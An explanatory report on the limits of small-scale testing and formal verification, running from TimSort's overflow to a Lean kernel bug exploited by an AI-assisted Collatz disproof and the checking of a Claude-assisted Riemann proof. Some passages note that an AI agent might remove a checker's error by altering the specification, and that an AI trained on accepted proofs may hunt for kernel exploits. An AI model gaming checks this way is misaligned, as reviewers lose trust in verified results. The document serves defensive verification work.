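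Gopinathan gives a five-line program that reproduces the overflow and notes that a fix was pending. The runtime's calculation could be proved correct over unbounded integers, but lean-zip's proofs don't cover the runtime. They also don't cover the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had a separate fault. It used the size in the header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

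### A rare combination in TimSort

Tim Peters designed the sorting algorithm TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java later adopted it. TimSort's best-known fault causes a crash only on very large arrays with an unusual pattern of data.

TimSort divides the input into runs, which are stretches that are already in order, and keeps a list of their lengths. Each time it adds a run, it merges some of the latest ones to restore an invariant. For any three consecutive runs with lengths A, B and C, oldest first, the invariant is

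A > B + C and B > C.

The lengths therefore grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the newest run back to the oldest, so even a huge array needs only a short list. Java's version reserved 40 places in it for the largest arrays.

The merging procedure, however, checked only the newest three runs. Suppose the run lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, which satisfy the invariant, and TimSort adds a run of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the newest three violate the invariant, and TimSort merges 25 and 20 into 45. This leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The newest three now satisfy the invariant, because 80 > 45 + 30 and 45 > 30, so the procedure stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the oldest three violate the invariant.

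One violation does no harm, and TimSort still sorts the array correctly. But an input that causes many violations can make the list outgrow its reserved space, and Java's version then crashes. The worst inputs need this much space:

| Array length | Places needed | Places reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 21 | 19, later 24 |
| 131,072 | 23 | 40 |
| 67,108,864 | 41 | 40 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 49 | 40 |

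Java's developers had already raised one of the stack sizes in their TimSort implementation from 19 to 24 after a bug report, but a fault remained that takes an array of about 67 million elements to expose. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) recount in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that de Gouw and his co-authors discovered it while trying to prove TimSort correct, in work published in 2015.

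Random arrays practically never trigger the TimSort crash, whatever their size, because it requires a long series of runs with carefully chosen lengths. TimSort extends short runs to a minimum length, which is at least 16 in Java for large arrays. The chance that 17 random elements are already in rising or falling order is about one in 180 trillion, so nearly all runs in random data have the minimum length.

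An unbounded list in the model could hide this fault, because if the list can never run out of space, a proof that the output is sorted doesn't need the invariant and can succeed. Unbounded integers wouldn't hide it, because the invariant fails for 120, 80 and 45 in any arithmetic.

A small search can find the fault if it tests the invariant as well as the output. The five runs in the example have only 275 elements in total. If the tester also removes the minimum run length, 33 elements are enough, in runs of 14, 10, 3, 2 and 4. Merging 3 and 2 leaves 14, 10, 5 and 4, which breaks the invariant because 14 is less than 10 + 5.

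De Gouw and his co-authors found the broken invariant in an afternoon. Proving their corrected version took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of them by hand, and they had to leave two long methods unproved. Their correction, which Python adopted, makes the merging procedure check one more run. Java's developers kept the old procedure and adjusted the reserved space instead. Auger and colleagues later found that Java's version could still fail.

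### Remedies and their costs

If a fault depends on a threshold, the cheapest remedy is often to lower the threshold during testing. With a buffer capacity of 3 or a limit of two connections, an ordinary small search can reach the faulty code. Using smaller integers works in the same way. With signed integers of w bits, the midpoint calculation in binary search first fails for an array of 2^(w−2) + 1 elements:

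| Bits | Largest integer | Smallest array that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 127 | 65 |
| 16 | 32,767 | 16,385 |
| 32 | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,825 |

Lowering a limit is easy only if the program lets the tester change it. Some limits, such as the number of processor registers a compiler assumes, are spread throughout the code. Lowering a limit too far also causes failures that could never happen at its real value. For example, a pool of worker threads may get stuck if it has only one thread, and even the corrected version of TimSort could crash on a large array if its list of runs had only ten places. Someone has to separate these false alarms from real faults.

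In a formal proof, the author can replace the 10,000 in the buffer example with a parameter N and prove the program correct for every N. This proof covers the real capacity but usually takes more work. Checking only N = 1, 2 and 3 takes less work, but it doesn't prove the program correct for N = 10,000 unless a theorem shows that a program correct for these three values is correct for all the others. The program might, for example, switch to a different method above 64 entries.

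Boundary values are quick to test when an input can hold a large number without much data. A tester that tries the lowest and highest value of each integer type would find the faults in Abs and in Lean's runtime almost immediately. Testing combinations of boundary values soon takes a lot of computation, since six inputs with ten values each already give a million cases. For binary search, the tester would also have to build an array of a billion elements. A number like 1,000,003 isn't on any standard list of boundary values.

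A solver can find large values without building large inputs. For the midpoint calculation, it can look for 32-bit integers that satisfy

0 ≤ low ≤ high and low + high < 0.

A solver can find the solution low = high = 2^30, whose sum wraps around to −2^31 in 32-bit signed arithmetic, without building an array. But someone has to tell the solver how wide the integers are, and long loops or many multiplications can make the problem too slow to solve. The disproof of the Mertens conjecture used a similar shortcut. It calculated with y, the natural logarithm of x, and never with x itself. In Kim and Nguyen's version, y has only 20 digits before the decimal point.

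Machine limits can also be part of the proof. If a programmer gives `low` and `high` a Dafny type with a fixed range, Dafny rejects the midpoint line until it can prove that the sum fits. This takes extra proof work and may require a narrower claim, such as a limit on the length of the array. Lean-zip's theorem, for example, covers only inputs smaller than 1 GiB.

Pólya's conjecture has no capacity parameter to reduce and no obvious boundary value to test, so the best early evidence against it came from theory. In 1942, Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply an unlikely relation among the zeros of the zeta function. His result didn't refute the conjecture, but it was a better indication of the truth than Lehmer's 600,000 successful checks in 1956.

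## Cases in which a small check settles every size

For Pólya's conjecture, theory could only cast doubt on a long series of successful checks. For some other claims, a theorem gives a size, and checking every case up to that size proves the claim for all sizes. For polynomial identities, a theorem limits the probability that a random test misses an error.

### Sorting networks and the 0-1 principle

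A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values on two wires and puts the smaller on the upper wire and the larger on the lower. Suppose an AI system proposes a network for 16 inputs. Testing it on every ordering of 16 different numbers would take 16!, or about 2.1 × 10^13, runs. According to the 0-1 principle, a network that sorts every input consisting of 0s and 1s sorts every input. It is therefore enough to test the 2^16 = 65,536 inputs of 0s and 1s, which takes a computer less than a second.

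The proof in Har-Peled's *Sorting Networks* (2023) turns any input that a network fails to sort into an input of 0s and 1s that it also fails to sort. For example, a three-wire network that compares wires 1 and 2, then wires 2 and 3, turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1) and then into (2, 1, 3), leaving 2 before 1. Replacing 1 with 0 and everything larger with 1 changes the input to (1, 1, 0), which the network turns into (1, 0, 1), also out of order.

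This works because the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers. A comparator therefore gives the same result whether the replacement happens before or after it, and so does a whole network of comparators. If a network outputs some number before a smaller number a, replacing every input number up to a with 0 and every number above a with 1 gives a binary input on which the network outputs a 1 before a 0.

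The guarantee holds only if every binary input is tested. The three-wire network fails only on (1, 1, 0), so a test that skipped that input would accept it. Each extra wire doubles the number of inputs, and a 64-wire network has about 1.8 × 10^19. A successful check also covers only the network tested, so it doesn't prove that the same construction works for 17 wires.

*Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) applies the principle to a harder question, whether any network of a given depth can sort n inputs. It narrows down the possible first two layers, then turns the question into a formula for a satisfiability solver. The formula only has to cover binary inputs.

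Lecture notes from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also titled *Sorting Networks*, give the conditions. The algorithm must be oblivious, meaning that the data don't affect which positions it compares, and it can inspect the values only by comparing them. Ordinary sorting programs rarely meet these conditions. Suppose a program sorts three numbers correctly unless they are strictly decreasing, in which case it returns them unchanged. Three binary values can't be strictly decreasing, so the program passes all eight binary tests but fails on (3, 2, 1).

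### Cutoffs for rings of processes

For a system with any number of identical processes, a cutoff is a number c such that if a property holds for systems of up to c processes, it holds for all larger ones too. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for token rings, in which processes communicate only by passing a single token around a ring.

The cutoff depends on how many processes the property involves at once. It is 2 for a property of each single process, such as that every request eventually succeeds (*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, 2014), and 4 for a property of each pair, such as mutual exclusion (*Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, 2013). If each process has three local states, a ring of four has at most 3⁴ × 4 = 324 states, counting the position of the token. A model checker like TLC can explore that ring and the smaller ones almost instantly.

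A small ring is enough because each process can observe little of the rest of the ring. Once a process has passed the token on, it can only wait for the token to return. The wait may be longer with 99 other processes than with one, but this doesn't affect a property that doesn't depend on the number of steps. One process can therefore stand in for all the others. When a property concerns two processes, they divide the rest of the ring into two stretches. Each stretch needs one stand-in, which makes four processes in total.

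Each condition removes a way to detect the size of the ring. The property can't refer to "the next step", since that would make counting possible. The token can't carry data, since each process could add 1 to its value. Emerson and Kahlon relax this condition by allowing the token's value to change a bounded number of times, which is enough for some leader-election protocols. The cutoff of 2 also assumes that the processes have no global inputs.

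Using a cutoff requires knowing its value, not just that it exists. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* states that, for any family of networks and any fixed number of processes, there is a cutoff for all properties that involve that many processes, describe single runs and don't refer to the next step. It also proves that for some families no algorithm can decide all such properties, which implies that no algorithm can calculate all the cutoffs.

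### Small models of logical formulas

The form of a formula can also limit the size of its smallest counterexample. An example is the claim that in a symmetric and transitive relation, any object related to something is also related to itself. A counterexample would contain objects a and b such that a is related to b but not to itself. If we deleted every other object, the relation would still be symmetric and transitive, because both conditions apply to all objects and so still hold when some are removed. It is therefore enough to check the 16 possible relations on two objects. None of them is a counterexample, so the claim holds for sets of any size, including infinite ones.

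The general result concerns the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, which consists of formulas of the form

∃x₁ … ∃xₘ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ φ,

where φ contains no quantifiers or function symbols. If such a formula is true in some structure, it is true in one with at most m + c objects, where c is the number of constants in the formula (or with one object if m + c is 0). To use this as a proof method, we write the negation of the claim in this form and search for a structure up to that size. In the example, m is 2 and c is 0.

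The theorem doesn't apply when the negation of a claim has "there is" after "for every". Consider the claim that every non-empty strict ordering has an element with nothing above it. Its negation requires that for every x there is some y above it. The claim is true for every finite ordering, so a search finds no counterexample at any scope, but it is false for the whole numbers. Function symbols cause the same problem, because deleting objects might remove the value of a function.

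### k-induction

A bounded model checker searches only the first k steps of a run. Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues entered such a tool in a verification contest and classified errors it didn't find as unreachable (*Applying Symbolic Bounded Model Checking to the 2012 RERS Greybox Challenge*). In one program, they stopped at 20 inputs and misclassified an error that needs 21. In another, they stopped at 7 and missed every reachable error, because each needs at least 8.

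With k-induction, the search can become a proof. It requires two checks:

1. The first k states of every run are good.
2. Any k consecutive good states lead only to another good state, even if no run can reach them.

If both succeed, the first k states are good, so state k + 1 is good, so state k + 2 is good, and so on.

For example, suppose that a three-bit counter starts at 0, returns to 0 after 2, and otherwise adds 1, with 7 wrapping around to 0. The claim is that it never reaches 5. Its transitions are

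0 → 1 → 2 → 0 and 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 0.

With k = 1, the second check fails because 4 is a good state and leads to 5. With k = 2, it fails because 3 and 4 are both good, and 3 leads to 4, which leads to 5. With k = 3, it succeeds because a failure would need another good state before 3, and no state leads to 3. The first check also succeeds because the first three states of the run, 0, 1 and 2, are all good, so the claim is proved.

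If the counter could also pause, the sequence 3, 3, …, 3, 4 would make the second check fail for every k. Ignoring sequences that repeat a state fixes this, and it is safe because the shortest run to a violation never repeats one. Every true property of this kind in a finite system can then be proved with some k, although that k may be as large as the longest path that repeats no state. Proving the stronger claim that the counter never exceeds 2 also works, and k = 1 is enough for it.

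In the proceedings of the *Second International Workshop on Bounded Model Checking* (Biere and Strichman, 2004), Armoni, Fix and colleagues describe how Intel used k-induction. Intel's tool increases k until the proof succeeds or k reaches a limit. This suits processor pipelines because looking back about d steps is often enough to prove a property that depends on a d-stage pipeline.

The automatic method typically failed on properties about sequences of events, such as a signal never being on twice in a row. The tool translated these properties into extra states that engineers could not easily interpret, so the engineers couldn't find a stronger claim to prove. Armoni and colleagues instead let engineers write the induction into the specification. They report verifying Pentium 4 control circuits orders of magnitude larger than traditional model checkers could handle.

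### Random tests of polynomial identities

The share of random inputs that expose an error is usually unknown, but for polynomial identities the Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives it a lower limit. Suppose that two polynomials differ and that their difference has total degree at most d. If a tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a set of S numbers, the two polynomials agree with probability at most

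d / S.

If a false polynomial identity has degree 10 and each variable is given a random value from a set of 1,000, one test misses the error with probability at most 1%, regardless of the number of variables. Five independent tests all miss it with probability at most 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

In the false identity (x + y)² = x² + y², the two sides differ by 2xy, which has degree 2 and is 0 only if x or y is 0. If the tester draws x and y from 0 to 999, at least one of them is 0 with probability 0.1999%, just under the limit of 0.2%.

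A few fixed tests can prove an identity between polynomials in a single variable. A non-zero polynomial of degree at most 10 has at most 10 roots, so two polynomials of degree at most 10 that agree at 11 different values are identical.

The lemma requires a known bound on the degree, and the degree can be much higher than it looks. Squaring a variable 30 times gives degree 2^30, and with 1,000 sample values the error bound d/S is then greater than 1, which makes it useless. An expression with a remainder or a branch is generally not a polynomial. The samples must also be unpredictable, because someone who knows them in advance can write a false identity that holds at those points.

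A tester that uses 32-bit arithmetic can get 0 on every sample from a nonzero polynomial, however many samples it draws. For example, 2^31·x(x + 1) isn't zero over the integers, but x(x + 1) is always even, so the polynomial's value is always a multiple of 2^32, which 32-bit arithmetic reduces to 0. Computing with exact integers, or modulo a suitably large prime, avoids this problem.

### Large tables in emulators and hypervisors

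Few programs match the conditions of such theorems exactly. In *Verification with Small and Short Worlds*, Sinha, Sturton and colleagues present S2W, a method that tries to establish a sufficient bound for each system separately. It is designed for systems with large tables, such as processor emulators and hypervisors, which run virtual machines.

The introductory example is a read-only memory with 2^32 addresses and a cache that holds the last value read. The claim is that the cached value always matches the memory. S2W first tries ordinary induction, which is k-induction with k = 1. This fails because of an unreachable state in which the cache holds a wrong value for an address that is not being read.

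S2W then builds a "small world". It picks an arbitrary address *a* and precisely models only the cache and the memory at *a*. Everything else can take any value at each step. The small world therefore allows every run of the original system and many others, so a proof for the small world also covers the original.

Next, S2W needs a "short world", a number k such that every state the small world can reach is reachable within k steps, so a search of k steps covers them all. S2W can prove this by showing that, in any sequence of k + 1 inputs, some can be dropped without changing the final state. This often works for tables because a new entry overwrites the old one. In the cache example, two steps are enough.

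Sinha and colleagues applied S2W to six case studies. Ordinary induction was enough for three, each in under five seconds. The others needed the full method:

| System | Steps to search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Address-translation cache in the Bochs emulator | 9 | about 70 minutes |
| Memory with a cache searched by key | 5 | about 20 seconds |
| Shadow page tables in a hypervisor | 4 | about a minute |

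The Bochs cache has 1,024 entries of 160 bits each, so it has far too many states to enumerate. The proof showed that translating an address with the cache gives the same result as translating it without it.

S2W isn't fully automatic, and no algorithm can solve this kind of problem in general. For the page tables, dropping inputs didn't work because an update can depend on earlier ones, so the researchers had to construct by hand 13 short command sequences that together reach every possible state. A counterexample in the small world may be spurious, since the parts that can take any value may behave in ways the real system never does. The proofs cover models of the systems, so an error in translating the Bochs code into its model would go unnoticed.

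### Shrinking a failing input

*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (Sotoudeh, 2025) presents Shrinker, a tool that tries to prove that whenever a program fails on an input, it also fails on a smaller one. If the proof succeeds, the program fails on no input, because inputs can't keep getting smaller forever.

One of Sotoudeh's examples sets every element of an array to 0, then goes through the array again and fails if any element is not 0. Shrinker checks arrays of length 0 and 1 directly. For a longer array, it compares a run on the whole array with a run on the same array without its first element, such as [3, 4, 10, 8] and [4, 10, 8]. The first element can't cause a failure, because the program has just set it to 0. After that, both runs do the same thing to the same elements, so a failure in the longer array would also occur in the shorter one. Shrinker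 does this without needing an explicit statement that all the elements are 0, a kind of fact that verifiers often have trouble finding.

Sotoudeh tested Shrinker on 105 verification tasks based on code from projects such as Linux, Git and Redis, with a limit of three hours per task:

| Data structure | Tasks | Shrinker | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 62 | 58 | 20 |
| Lists | 26 | 20 | 9 |
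| Trees | 17 | 13 | 16 |

The solved string and list tasks took at most about 30 seconds each. All four unsolved string tasks involve `strcat`, which joins two strings by moving through both arrays at once, starting in the middle of one and at the beginning of the other.

Shrinker is meant for loops that move forward through a structure one element at a time. Sotoudeh makes no claims for nested structures, such as lists of strings, and the tool would need changes to handle loops that skip elements. Shrinker rejects C code with unions or function pointers, and allows a recursive call only as the function's last step. Linked inputs can't share nodes or contain cycles, although the test code can build a cyclic list from an acyclic one. All the tasks involve correct programs, and Sotoudeh recommends a separate tool for finding bugs.

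He began this work to understand the small scope hypothesis. He writes that it seems implausible for a five-line list-deletion routine to work up to size 1007 and fail at 1008. Shrinker's argument explains why this is implausible for programs that do essentially the same thing on a smaller input. It also explains why the buffer that fails only when it holds 10,000 entries is different. Removing one insertion from the shortest failing run removes the failure, so no smaller run reveals the bug.

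### When a specification leaves the required form

S2W, Shrinker and k-induction each have to prove the step from small cases to large ones for the system at hand. If a program doesn't suit the method, the proof attempt fails, which wastes time but doesn't lead to a false accept. The risk of a false accept is higher with the 0-1 principle, cutoffs, small-model bounds and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, because their conditions concern the form of the claim or program, and a search can finish successfully without anyone having checked those conditions.

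Suppose that a language model writes a TLA+ specification of a token ring with processes numbered from 1. A process should enter the critical section only if it holds the token, but the model adds an exception:

```
CanEnter(p) == token = p \/ p > 4
```

Mutual exclusion holds in a ring of up to four processes because the exception never applies. A pipeline that relied on the cutoff of 4 for mutual exclusion would therefore accept the specification for every size. But in a ring of five, process 5 can enter the critical section while another process holds the token. The processes all run the same code, but their behavior depends on their numbers, so they aren't identical in the sense the theorem requires.

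This example is invented, but real protocols also compare process numbers. ZooKeeper uses server numbers to break ties when it elects a leader. The token-ring theorem does not cover a specification that describes this correctly, so a successful check of four servers is only a screen.

TLC can detect some of these comparisons. If its configuration declares the processes as model values, which have no numerical order, evaluating `p > 4` stops the run with an error. The pipeline should set this declaration itself, since an AI agent might otherwise remove the error by switching back to integers. TLC raises no error for a condition such as `Cardinality(Procs) > 4`, which depends on the size of the ring but doesn't compare process numbers.

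Comparisons are less of a problem in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, because the rules of an ordering can be stated using only "for every". The formula can treat 4 as a constant in the ordering without specifying how many processes come before it. The claim that two processes can never enter at the same time then has a counterexample with only two objects, in which process "4" holds the token and the other process comes after it. These correspond to processes 4 and 5 in the real ring. But if the specification also calculates the next process as p + 1, it uses a function, and the size bound no longer applies.

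## The Collatz disproof that Lean accepted in July 2026

In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. When a proof does this, the theorem is still in doubt even though the kernel accepted it.

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. From 6, for example, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a number for which it fails.

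### Two bugs and one file

Ramana Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, whose Claude agent had found the overflow in Lean's runtime, reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. `False` is Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof. Anything follows from it, so the bug could have made the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released a patched version the same day. Leonardo de Moura later described the case in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

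The bug was in how the kernel checks declarations of new data types. For one complicated kind of type, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of the declaration and checks that version instead. In an unusual case, the auxiliary version left out one of the original expressions, so the kernel never checked that expression.

Ordinary Lean code can't trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files checks the same expression and rejects it. An exploit needs code that sends the declaration straight to the kernel. Such code has legitimate uses but is unusual in a proof about whole numbers, so a text search for it would be an easy way to find files that deserve a closer look.

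Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but because of an unrelated bug it failed to verify a type name inside that expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the file.

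According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had become strong enough to find such bugs. In another case that fits his suggestion, a release note from Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a different kernel bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

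### Why a search couldn't test the claim

Let Tᵏ(n) be the number that the procedure reaches from n after k steps. The Collatz conjecture is that

for every n there is a k such that Tᵏ(n) = 1.

The disproof claimed the opposite:

there is an n such that Tᵏ(n) ≠ 1 for every k.

The disproof claimed that some number never reaches 1 but didn't name it, so there was no specific number to test. Trying other numbers couldn't refute the claim, because that would take a proof that every number reaches 1, which is the Collatz conjecture itself.

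Any counterexample to the Collatz conjecture would have to be very large. Barina (2026), in *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, reports that every number below 2075 × 2^60, or about 2.4 × 10^21, reaches 1, which is the limit as of 7 November 2026. A modern graphics processor checks 2^40 numbers, about 1.1 trillion, in five seconds. At that speed, doubling the limit would take a single processor about 345 years, and the counterexample could still be larger.

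If the disproof had included a specific number, anyone could have run the procedure on it. The mathematician Elsenhans reports an algorithm that can do this for numbers with a billion decimal digits on a standard PC. If the number reached 1, the disproof would be wrong. If the procedure returned to an earlier number without reaching 1, it would repeat forever and the disproof's claim would be true. The run might also do neither, however long it continued.

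Asking for a concrete number is therefore a useful screen for existence claims, but a proof can be valid without one. Odlyzko and te Riele's disproof of the Mertens conjecture, for example, didn't give an explicit counterexample.

### Unfinished steps and added axioms

Several screens check the proof file instead of the claim. The first is to build the file and look for unfinished steps. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a text search can find it. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (July 2025) asked Lean users about a supposed proof of the conjecture that was only about 140 lines long. When one of them tried it in Lean's online editor, the server didn't start. Kumar's file built without errors and contained no `sorry`, so it passed this screen.

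A theorem can also depend on an unfinished proof in another file. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including assumptions in the files it relies on. A missing proof appears as `sorryAx`. If a file declares the result it needs as a new axiom, that axiom appears too. The list should normally contain at most three entries, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard axioms of Lean's logic.

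Rejecting every theorem that uses another axiom would be too strict for some software proofs. In their FVSpec benchmark, Dougherty and colleagues report any extra axioms to reviewers but don't automatically reject a proof for having them, because the translated programs use axioms to stand for databases, clocks and other outside systems.

An exploit of the July bug needs no extra axiom, because the kernel accepts the invalid step as an ordinary part of the proof. Listing the proof's axioms therefore can't reveal the exploit.

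### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

A file can also contain a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose it defines the Collatz procedure with 3n − 1 instead of 3n + 1. Starting from 5, the procedure gives 14, 7, 20, 10 and 5 again, so it never reaches 1. The file could correctly prove that some number never reaches 1, with no bug in Lean and no unusual axiom, but the theorem wouldn't be about the Collatz conjecture.

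Lean's Comparator tool is designed to catch such substitutions. The user writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm its code can do, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem matches the trusted copy and runs the exported proof through the kernel again. A participant in a *Zulip Chat Archive* discussion suggests preparing trusted files that depend only on Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, so that anyone who claims a result has a clear target.

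Comparator would have stopped an exploit of the bug that Hulin found, because such an exploit works only if the malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz bug is more serious because the invalid declaration survives the export, and the kernel wrongly accepts it again when checking the exported copy. According to the release note for the fix (Lean, 2026), this bug can be exploited even with comparator.

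### Independent kernels

Lean4checker couldn't have caught the Collatz bug either. It replays the stored proofs from a finished build through the official kernel, so it can catch theorems that were added without a kernel check, but the kernel did check Kumar's file and accepted it.

A second checker should protect against such bugs, but neither Lean4lean nor Nanoda did so in the Collatz case. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported the relevant code from it. Nanoda's code was independent, but it had a different bug, which the file also exploited.

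Adding checkers can reduce the chance that all of them have an exploitable bug. For example, if each checker has one 10% of the time, independently of the others, two checkers both have one 1% of the time, and three all have one 0.1% of the time. These numbers are invented, and they don't measure how hard the bugs are to find. A flawed proof written in good faith would be wrongly accepted only if it happened to trigger a bug in every checker, which is very unlikely. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may search for exploits, because training that rewards every accepted proof also rewards proofs that exploit bugs.

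Comparator can run nanoda as well as the official kernel, but the example configuration that Lean publishes leaves nanoda off, so a pipeline that copies it must turn nanoda on to get the added protection. Both checkers also need to be current. A pipeline should record which versions accepted each proof and recheck the proof after any fix to a bug that let false theorems through.

The Lean Kernel Arena, on Lean's website, publicly compares more than a dozen checkers. On its tests, nano-lean takes about a minute and nanoda takes 16 minutes. Some entries are variants of the same program, so there are fewer independent designs than entries.

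### Trying to prove False

Kumar's file failed the last screen, which checks whether a proof's method could also prove something known to be false. The disproof alone couldn't show this, because nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, so its negation isn't known to be false. Gopinathan had to isolate the part of the file that the kernel wrongly accepted and use it to prove `False` directly. This showed that the error was in the kernel, whether or not the conjecture is true.

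A version that takes less work is to change the problem so that the answer is known. If we replace 3n + 1 with n + 1, every number reaches 1, because halving an even number makes it smaller, and an odd number n above 1 leads in two steps to (n + 1)/2, which is also smaller. A proof that some number never reaches 1 should now fail. If Lean still accepts it, something is wrong with the checking. This works like mutation testing for programs, except that the change is to the theorem. If Lean rejects it, that is weak evidence that the original proof is sound, since even a bad proof may stop working after a small edit.

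Mathematicians use a similar test on attempted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has much in common with the Riemann zeta function, but some of its zeros are in places where the hypothesis doesn't allow them. An argument that works for both functions must therefore contain an error.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, on which the wave analysis of Pólya's conjecture relies, had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional written version. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 47,000 hours, or roughly 24 years of full-time work.

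The statement is only a few lines long. In Mathlib it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

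A reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta` and the definitions it uses, but not the 17 million lines. If the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement, nothing in the proof can change what the theorem means.

There is also evidence that the definitions are right. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed this theory in Mathlib and used it to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers. A faulty definition might well have prevented that proof. Their paper includes the formal statement of the hypothesis and came out more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he couldn't have adapted the statement to suit his proof.

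### How people checked it

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. They ran the checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization (the non-profit that develops Lean) endorsed.

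Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel. The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry`. Two other checkers, Nanoda and con-leche, accepted the full exported proof.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two separate comparison tools confirmed the main theorems match the intended statements. Lean4lean also accepted every module. On 22 November, the official kernel was still checking the full export, in a separate run from the module-by-module replay.

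These checks cover the weaknesses in the Collatz case better than a single kernel would. The communities also used con-ron. According to their statement, con-ron and con-leche come with formal proofs that neither checker can accept an incorrect proof. If those proofs also cover the soundness of Lean's logic, they must assume something beyond Lean's own axioms, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The two checkers may not be fully independent, since they have the same scores on the Lean Kernel Arena's tests.

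In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says he is 98 or 99% confident in the proof. The proof could be wrong despite these checks only if all the checkers accepted the same invalid step, or if Lean's logic or the formal statement is flawed.

### Shorter versions and the prize

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter Lean proofs of the same results, which they had also produced with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the version meant to be readable at about 300,000 lines and the compact one at 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later, and the tools he used found no errors.

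Reading the compact version at ten seconds a line would take about 211 hours, although dense code takes longer to understand. The shorter proofs make it much easier to find an exploit by inspection, but they aren't independent confirmation, because an exploit in the original could have survived the rewriting.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require that the solution be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

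Alpöge has said he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein is using several AI models to help him write an account of it for mathematicians. His 22 November draft is 265 pages, and several of its intermediate results still lack proofs that people can easily follow.
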